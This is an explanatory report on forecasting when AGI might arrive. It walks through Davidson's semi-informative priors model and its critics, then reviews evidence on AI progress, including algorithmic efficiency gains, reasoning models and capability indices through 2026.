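In a hypothetical machine with 100 parts, each part goes twenty years on average between improvements, and each improvement abruptly cuts the cost of the whole machine by 2%. An engineer who works on one part may see no improvement for decades and then a breakthrough. In a typical year, however, about five parts improve and the machine gets roughly 10% cheaper. In three years out of four, between three and seven parts improve, so the cost falls by 6% to 13%. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a decade, so the trend looks even steadier.

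A switch between rival methods can be equally hard to see. Sood and colleagues report that liquid-crystal screens first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and moved decisively ahead in 2001. Someone who always bought the screen with the highest resolution would have switched technologies when the two were close, so the switch need not have brought a large jump in resolution.

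The smoothing fails if one improvement is much bigger than the rest, as with the atomic bomb, or if all the parts depend on the same advance. It also fails if the machine does not work at all until one particular part is ready. Even when the total is smooth, its continued growth can still depend on more breakthroughs. In the imaginary machine, all of the 10% a year comes from breakthroughs, and the trend continues only as long as people keep making about five a year.

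## How long ambitious goals take once a field pursues them

A goal that nobody has reached has no cost history to extrapolate, but a forecaster can still compare how many years people have been trying with how long similar goals took. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), did this for AGI and put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%. Davidson counts an AI as AGI only if it costs no more than a human would for the same work.

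Davidson deliberately ignored most of what people know about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how many people were researching AI, how much computation they were using and whether they had built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI, and offered the answer as a starting point that readers could adjust with other evidence.

### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic

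The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

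For AGI, each year of AI research can count as a trial. The field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without achieving AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule of succession gives implausibly high odds of AGI when applied from the start of the field in 1956. With no earlier trials to count, the researchers at Dartmouth should, by this rule, have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends too much on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year probability to 99%, and counting two-year periods lowers it to 83%.

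Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule doesn't account for this, so its estimates of the chance of success start too high and are still too high after decades of failure. Davidson makes the same criticism of the Lindy rule, which gives nearly the same estimates as Laplace's rule after a long run of failures.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's arithmetic but let the forecaster choose four things the rule fixes. The most important is the first-trial probability, *f*, the chance of success assigned to the first year of serious effort. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson's central value is 1/300.

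The number of "virtual successes", *v*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/*f* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose *f*, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/100, and the field fails for fifty years. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thought was far too big a drop, because fifty failures are not very surprising if each year had a 1% chance of success. He preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly used 1.

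The start date determines how many failures count. Davidson mostly used 1956, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/300. With the same first-trial probability, the chance is 4.8% for a start in 2000, about when a machine with the computing power of a human brain first became available for a billion dollars. Davidson also tried 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally from then adds almost 7,000 failures and cuts the chance to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times, and when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted for only 140 to 220 modern years and the chance was about 3%.

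The remaining input is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computation. With calendar years and one virtual success, the whole forecast fits in one line. The chance of failing next year is (1/*f* − 1 + *n*)/(1/*f* + *n*). If one multiplies this by the chances of failing in the following years, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of no success in the next *m* years is

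(1/*f* − 1 + *n*) / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

With *f* = 1/300, 65 failed years and 16 years to go, the probability of no AGI by 2036 is 364/380, or 95.8%, which leaves 4.2% for AGI by then. Counting 64 failed years gives the same rounded percentages. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful visual guide to the model, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. That value would make the chance of AGI by 2036 about 15%.

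A long record of failure lowers a forecast only slightly if the forecaster already expected a long wait. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of success in the first 16 years was 5.1%, and 65 years of failure lower the 16-year chance by less than one percentage point. With Laplace's *f* = 1/2, the same 65 years lower it from 94% to about 20%. Davidson concluded that a forecast well below 5% must come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

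### The same calculation from the end of 2026

If AGI on Davidson's definition has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The chance of no AGI is then

(299 + 71) / (299 + 71 + 10) = 370/380,

so the chance of AGI is 2.6%.

The forecast therefore fell from 4.2% to 2.6% over six years in which AI improved enormously. Nearly all of the fall comes from having less time left, since the chance for a single year barely changed, from 1/365 to 1/371. That chance didn't rise with AI's progress because the model's only input each year is whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI solves famous mathematical problems counts the same as a year without any progress.

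Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021. He expected it to make near-term forecasts too high because AI systems were then so far from AGI. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI for the next five years should count those years as failures in advance. Doing so lowered his overall estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. By late 2026, much of the evidence the model leaves out supports a higher estimate.

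### Counting research and computation instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done on AI, measured in researcher-years. In a standard economic model of research, each 1% increase in that total raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, and Davidson assumed that each of these rises has the same chance of producing AGI.

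Research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Davidson treated this as the normal pace behind his calendar-year figures. AI research seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, which packs about two and a half times as many trials into each year, because ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5. One can get close to his result by multiplying the failed and remaining years in the formula by 2.5:

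40 / (299 + 162.5 + 40) ≈ 8%.

This is twice the calendar-year figure. From the end of 2026, the same shortcut gives about 5%.

Davidson's third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the computation used in the largest AI training run so far. He measured growth from the computation one dollar would have bought in 1956 to the amount used to train GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion over that period, so the total had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. He expected three more by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, and six if it cost $100 billion. With his central inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% and 13%, respectively. He also tried versions that compare AI training with the computation in a human brain over thirty years, or in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution. Averaging all the versions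 gave 15%.

Spending grew faster than Davidson's lower assumption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In this version of the model, past growth that did not produce AGI counts as failed trials and lowers the probability, while future growth adds trials and raises it. If the largest training run grew a thousandfold between GPT-3 and the end of 2026 and will grow another thousandfold by 2036, a rough calculation for this report, using his central inputs, gives about a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. If the largest run never grew again, there would be no more trials and the chance would be zero. That is hard to believe, since researchers could still find better methods.

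Davidson's model also handles end-points badly. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ operations of training and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If she spreads the 90% evenly over the twenty factors of ten, the first three together get 13.5%. The model would give them more than 50%, because its distributions have such long tails that they can leave only 10% beyond 10⁴⁰ by putting most of the rest near 10²⁰. Davidson recommends a different distribution for people who believe in an end-point.

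For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three kinds of trial 30% of the weight and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI by 2020 had been very likely, which produced his central estimate of 8%. More sceptical choices gave 1% and more aggressive ones 18%.

### Four reference classes

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it, but he considered all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

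The class Davidson trusted most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 are successes, so the list leaves out goals that fields pursued but didn't reach. Davidson's cautious estimate allows for this by giving AGI only a 25% chance in the field's first hundred years, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. At least half of the 11 took 75 years or less, so if they are typical of successes, the 25% implies that at least half of such goals are never reached. His optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within fifty years.

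Davidson also looked at technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. The outcomes are not yet known, so he used this class as a check on the others. If ten transformative technologies are in progress and each has a high first-trial probability, several should arrive every decade. He expected fewer than 0.5 per decade, which suggested an upper limit of 1/100 on each technology's first-trial probability. Expecting fewer than 0.25 would lower that limit to 1/300.

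Another upper limit comes from technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two in history and that the chance of one in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI would be only one possible technology of this kind, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, and its first-trial probability should be below 1/130.

The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least informative, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

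The table puts each value into the formula for calendar years, with a start in 1956 and one virtual success.

| Reference class | Use | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a field tried to build | Lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Same | Cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Same | Optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% | 7.7% |
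| Technologies in progress in 2020 | Upper limit | 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Same | Stricter upper limit | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Technologies that transformed society | Upper limit | 1/130 | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | Estimate | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |

### Choosing a class

The figures in the last column differ by a factor of more than twenty. The biggest gap is within a single class, the 11 technologies, which give estimates from 0.3% to 7.7% depending on how many failures one thinks the list leaves out. Without the lower limit of 1/3,000, the figures differ by a factor of three.

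Davidson recommends using several classes and giving more weight to those that more closely resemble the case. He did not find a formula for the weighting useful, and chose 1/300 by judgement, though he said the true value was perhaps higher. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Ancient ambitions would give a much lower rate, though one on the suggested list, flying to the moon, has been achieved. A forecaster's existing opinion of AGI can determine the choice of class, and the resulting rate then reflects that opinion instead of testing it. Someone who already thinks AGI is a fantasy will find ancient ambitions a natural class, while someone who thinks of it as an engineering project will prefer the 11 technologies.

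Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, criticized loose appeals to the outside view in his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*. He observed that people used the term for reference classes, extrapolating trends, averaging several models, deferring to experts and distrusting strange conclusions. Research on how well people predict the length of projects supports using reference classes, at least in some settings, but doesn't automatically support the other methods. Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

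The criticism applies to parts of Davidson's model, which he calls an outside view while admitting that he stretches the term slightly. The rate for conjectures is a base rate in the ordinary sense, but the limit from technologies in progress is his own expectation about the next decade, and the weights on the three kinds of trial are his intuitions. These judgments may be sensible, but Kahneman's story about the curriculum team is not evidence for them.

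It helps to decide what would make a class relevant before looking at its rate. The 11 technologies are relevant because scientists in an established field were deliberately pursuing a goal that experts considered possible, which is also true of AGI. That is a better reason than a shared level of ambition, which is about all that AGI has in common with immortality. Even a well-chosen class leaves open what to count as a trial. With the first-trial probability fixed at 1/300 a year, defining trials by computation instead of calendar years raised Davidson's estimate from 4% to 15%, a larger change than the difference between most of the classes.

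### When several goals must be met

AGI may require several separate achievements, such as good planning, memory and vision. Davidson modelled this by giving each goal its own first-trial probability and multiplying the chances of achieving each one. To keep the comparison fair, he held the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. With two goals, each then has a first-trial probability of about 1/100.

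If AGI requires meeting two goals, the chance of meeting both in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the simple model with one goal. This seems more realistic, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Lower chances in the early years leave more probability for later ones, so the yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after a few decades. Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When the goals have to be met one after another, the early chances stay low for longer, but after about fifty years the yearly chance is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

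These results assume that the forecaster doesn't know which goals remain. Knowing this would be far more informative than only counting years. From the end of 2026, the two-goal model gives a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2036. If researchers have already met one goal, the chance of meeting the other by then is 5.6%. If both remain, the chance of meeting both is 0.056², or about 0.3%.

The model also assumes that the goals are independent, so quick success on one doesn't make quick success on another more likely. If a single method produces several abilities at once, multiplying the goals' probabilities underestimates the chance of AGI. Davidson called the assumption fairly unrealistic but noted that it only has to hold roughly, for two of the goals, to make a difference.

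### What the reviewers objected to

Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that scatter them, so that readers have to search for them. In Davidson's work, that search leads to choices such as the weights on research and computation, which account for most of the difference between estimates of 4% and 8%.

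Another academic reviewer objected to giving a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both say 50%, but the first is much surer of the number. The reviewer wanted Davidson to use a set of weighted probability distributions and ask what people should do given that set.

Davidson replied with a made-up example in which this changes the decision. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four out of five equally plausible distributions imply AGI is far away, and the fifth implies it is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so it is better not to invest. But a cautious person who wants to avoid the largest possible regret should invest, because she risks losing 1 by investing and 2 by not investing. Davidson accepted that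 his method suits people who go by averages and left other ways of deciding for future work.

The same reviewer thought that ten clever people would come up with factors that Davidson had missed, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first. And if AGI needs three breakthroughs in a row, the forecaster has to recalculate after each one, which the simple model doesn't allow for. The reviewer also thought conjectures were more relevant than Davidson did, because they offer some evidence of how often breakthroughs happen in general.

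Davidson defended assuming a constant chance of success per trial by arguing that other models with similar inputs would give similar answers. The sequential model provides some support for this, but he tried only a few alternatives. He had also hoped to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but had not done so.

### Mathematical conjectures in 2026

The class of conjectures allows at least a partial test, because it covers many problems and people record when somebody solves one. At 1/170 a year, 100 open problems should produce

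100 × 1/170 × 1/2 ≈ 0.3

solutions in six months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 among the 100 most discussed open problems in the six months to early December 2026, about a hundred times as many. During that period, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

AI Impacts used notable conjectures that nobody had explicitly selected for difficulty, while djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Ranking by mentions may favour famous problems that many people had already failed to solve. But djbinder also looked at earlier years and found fewer than 32 solutions from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year. The previous record for a single year was four. The rate rose at least seventyfold from the 1992–2025 average, so the difference between the samples can't explain the jump.

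A second count is unusual because it includes failed attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. At the old rate, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to solve that many of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000.

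The low cost helps explain why the old rate stopped being a useful forecast once a company could try thousands of problems with a machine. That rate described what human mathematicians had achieved given their number, methods and working hours, and it may still describe that well.

Adding the new data to the old still gives a low forecast. The old data contain at most 31 solutions in 3,400 problem-years (100 problems over 34 years). Adding 32 solutions in another 50 problem-years gives at most 63 in 3,450, or about 1.8% a year, which predicts only about one solution per 100 problems in the next six months. A forecaster who uses only the latest six months should expect about 22 of the remaining 68 problems to be solved in the next six. This may be too many, because AI has probably solved the problems that suit it best first. The mathematician Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed.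 Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October release a watershed, but notes that it made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with other parts of mathematics.

AI improved at mathematics for years but barely affected the record of famous open problems until it could solve them, so someone who watched only the list of solved conjectures would have had little warning. djbinder recalls that a few years earlier people were mocking AI models because they could not reliably multiply numbers, and that in mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aeroplanes similarly improved for sixteen years before one could set a record for crossing the Atlantic.

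A hundredfold increase in solved conjectures does not imply a hundredfold increase in the chance of AGI, because a computer can check a proof, but many of the tasks in Davidson's definition of AGI have no such test. But if AI does a growing share of AI research, calendar years are no longer comparable trials for AGI either. Counting trials by research effort can allow for this, if that effort includes work done by AI. Suppose AI helps increase the total research ever done on AI a thousandfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036. With Davidson's central inputs, the chance of AGI by then would be about 26%, compared with 5% if research keeps growing by 11% a year. The four reference classes offer no evidence on whether research will grow a thousandfold.

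## How AI itself has advanced

Most records of AI progress track smaller steps than the list of solved conjectures does. They help show how much of the improvement came from scaling, how much from changes in method, and whether those changes are visible in the trends.

### Chess programs and AlexNet

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since 1984 by having them play each other. The top rating rose by roughly 50 points a year until 2018, and AI Impacts found no jump in the series equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress.

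A major change of method came near the end of that period. Older chess programs searched through millions of positions and scored them with rules that people had written. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the best older programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. Critics complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, so two years may be too high.

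The change that mattered most for today's AI came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an image recognition competition in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Much of the field soon switched to deep learning. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. That drop of 9.4 percentage points equals almost four years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year. It took one year, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

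On this measure, AlexNet could not have been ten years ahead. Even a program that made no mistakes would have gained 25.8 points, which is 10.75 years of progress, and so arrived 9.75 years early. Any trend that is already improving this fast leaves little room for a ten-year jump, and two earlier data points are barely enough to establish a trend. The lack of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems.

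### Measuring a method by the computation it saves

Years are also an awkward unit because AI companies have increased their use of computation so quickly. A record may jump because of a better method or a much bigger training run. To separate the two, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training computation the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 50 units of computation to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10, the gain is 5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

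The most direct way to estimate an efficiency gain is an ablation experiment, in which researchers train a model with and without one component and compare how much computation each version needs to reach the same score. This is too expensive with the largest models, so most estimates rely on models that companies have already built. Researchers can pick a score and track how the computation needed to reach it fell over time, or fit a statistical model to the scores, computation and release dates of many systems.

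Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes serious problems with both approaches. Companies often keep their training computation secret, and few tests stay useful for long because models soon get nearly everything right. The resulting trend lines have only a handful of data points, and some imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold in a year. The statistical models use more data but depend on assumptions. One model that Ho helped build assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

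Ho and colleagues used that model in 2024 to produce the best-known estimate of steady improvement. They found that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the computation needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months. Over about the same period, the computation that companies used grew by seven factors of ten. Since 22,000 is about 4.3 factors of ten, better methods would account for 4.3 of the 11.3 factors of ten in combined growth, or 38%, and scaling for the other 62%.

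### Two changes that became more valuable with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain, but at first they could account for very little of it. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the neural-network design that most language researchers used before it, and tested a range of later improvements to the transformer. Most of these saved less than half the computation. Together, they made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

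They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened because each doubling of computation removed a fixed percentage of the avoidable error, and that percentage was larger for the transformer. They extrapolated that switching from the LSTM to the transformer reduced the computation needed about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs, and that switching to even an early kind of transformer reduced it 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

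The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers balance model size against training data. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a bigger model or train a smaller one on more data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in computation on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The earlier mistake mattered little in small models but more in large ones, and by 2023 correcting it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

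All the improvements whose value did not depend on scale added a factor of about 2.6. The three numbers multiply to roughly 3,400, and Gundlach and colleagues give the total as 3,360. Because the gains multiply, one has to use logarithms to divide up the credit:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 88%.

The transformer alone accounts for 72%. Sherry and Thompson found the same uneven pattern in algorithms generally, where a few families made enormous gains and about half barely improved.

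The exact figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3. According to Ho, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions concern models trained with more than 10²². An earlier version of the results put the total gain above 20,000 at a scale of 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also note that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so LSTMs may look worse than they were. The finding that two big changes account for most of the gain is more believable than the total, because it held when they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction.

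### One switch, counted every year

If the transformer became more valuable with scale, much of the apparently steady progress may come from that one invention in 2017. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that the transformer was *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody invented anything in between. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would still measure a tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 39% a year.

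Whether AI efficiency appears to grow over time can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

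Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving is mostly an artifact. He thinks the core training methods, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improved by perhaps a factor of ten between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He does not think progress was otherwise slow, and he credits much of it to better data, engineering that gets more out of each chip, and techniques such as reasoning, whose benefits are hard to express as savings. But he expects the engineering gains to run out, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

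As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, roughly 600 times less. He suggests the reduction might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better training methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

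Ho's own best guess in 2026 was much higher, about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The estimates differ partly because Ho counts better data and all the training that follows pretraining, a model's first pass through huge amounts of text. But he is uneasy about his number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times more efficient, even though the two designs look fairly similar.

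The nanochat figures are lower even on Ho's broad definition. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the gain is about 100-fold in seven years, or just under twofold a year. However, nanochat is tiny by current standards, and Ho was estimating progress in the largest models. If methods gain value with scale, progress should be slower in small models, so the two estimates may disagree less than they appear to.

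Forecasters should not treat computation and methods as independent trends. If companies stopped increasing the computation used in their training runs, part of the measured progress in methods would stop too. Promising methods would also be harder to recognize, because a method that greatly improves large models may look unimpressive in a small-scale test.

But progress does not always require a bigger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model. GPT-5 still did far better on most tests. The transformer's growing advantage cannot explain this, since both models are transformers and the newer one used less computation.

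### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best-measured recent change in AI methods. OpenAI released the first version of one such model, o1, in September 2024. It was probably GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This training taught o1 to work through a problem at length before answering.

Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They plotted the scores of OpenAI's models without reasoning training against pretraining computation and fitted an S-shaped curve. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the curve reached o1's score at about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining computation. The reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the computation.

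Researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second was essentially the first plus reasoning training. The gains from this training ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the test and how long the model could think, with a central estimate of around 10.

Some of this gain comes from using more computation to answer each query. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text per answer as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to longer thinking and half to training. Reasoning was therefore a change of method that gave companies a new way to scale, much as the Wrights' control system made larger aircraft possible.

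The estimates are rough because Ho and Berg had few data points, were not sure which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements that OpenAI made in the meantime. The gain also varies by subject. About 10% of the benchmarks (standard tests) they looked at showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped enormously in competition mathematics, but barely helped with creative writing or guessing where somebody took a photograph.

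Ho and Berg thought reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on the tests they used. Gundlach and colleagues' figures of 77 and 352 for the transformer suggest the opposite, but they describe a mature invention at large scale. In their small experiments, the figure was only about 8. Reasoning models were less than a year old when Ho and Berg measured them, so it is too early to rank the two.

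### The faster trend since 2024

To see whether reasoning changed the overall pace, one needs a measure that lasts longer than a single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They gave every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and chose the values that best fit the known scores:

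score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above that should score 88%. Two models can therefore share a scale even if nobody gave them the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

The formula contains no dates, so it does not force progress to look smooth. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which is only roughly true. For example, Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test with photographs. The index also averages over many tasks, so it can rise steadily even when models gain a single ability suddenly.

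Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure sped up by about 40% in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* finds that, for recent models alone, the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of the original seven, which would be a much larger acceleration. It cautions that the faster growth may be due to METR's use of coding tasks, which get a lot of attention from AI companies.

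The break in Epoch AI's index comes five months before the first reasoning model. Something else may have contributed to the break, but its date is also imprecise. If the data contain a jump in the autumn as well as a steeper slope, two connected straight lines fitted to them will tend to meet before the jump.

The jump was small by the standards of AI Impacts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and the full version of o1 scored about 142 that December. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, that 12-point gain would have taken a year and a half instead of half a year. So a change of method equivalent to roughly ten times more pretraining put the index about one year ahead of its old trend. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a jump of more than 80 points, more than twice the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The lasting effect was on the slope of the trend, which a count of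 discontinuities would miss.

### Testing whether the acceleration is real

Almost any noisy series will seem to speed up somewhere if one searches for the right place to split it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date, predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, recorded its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that bends to fit random fluctuations will usually do badly on this test, because later fluctuations will be different.

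They applied the test to four measures: the overall index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data cannot show whether progress switched to a new constant rate or will keep getting faster. The two possibilities imply very different forecasts for the 2030s.

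The two-line description also relies on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models before the first one existed. Anyone who extrapolated the old trend that spring would have predicted a score of about 140 for November 2025, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

WeirdML is the exception, and a single straight line fit it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on those conditions. This supports the objection that the acceleration reflects what companies train for. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. AI progress may have sped up only on those tasks.

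The evidence for this objection is limited. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily fail to show up in it. Ho and Berg also found at least some benefit from reasoning on about 90% of benchmarks. Most likely, the improvement was broad but smaller outside mathematics and coding. A forecaster interested in AGI should therefore discount the 90% acceleration. A forecaster interested in when AI will speed up AI research should discount it less, since much of that work is programming.

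### Anthropic and Google in 2026

A possible second acceleration began with Anthropic's models. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal tests, and its scores had followed a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Mythos scored about 8 points more than a model from two months earlier. The estimated acceleration depended heavily on which model was taken as the start of the faster trend. Progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began one model later.

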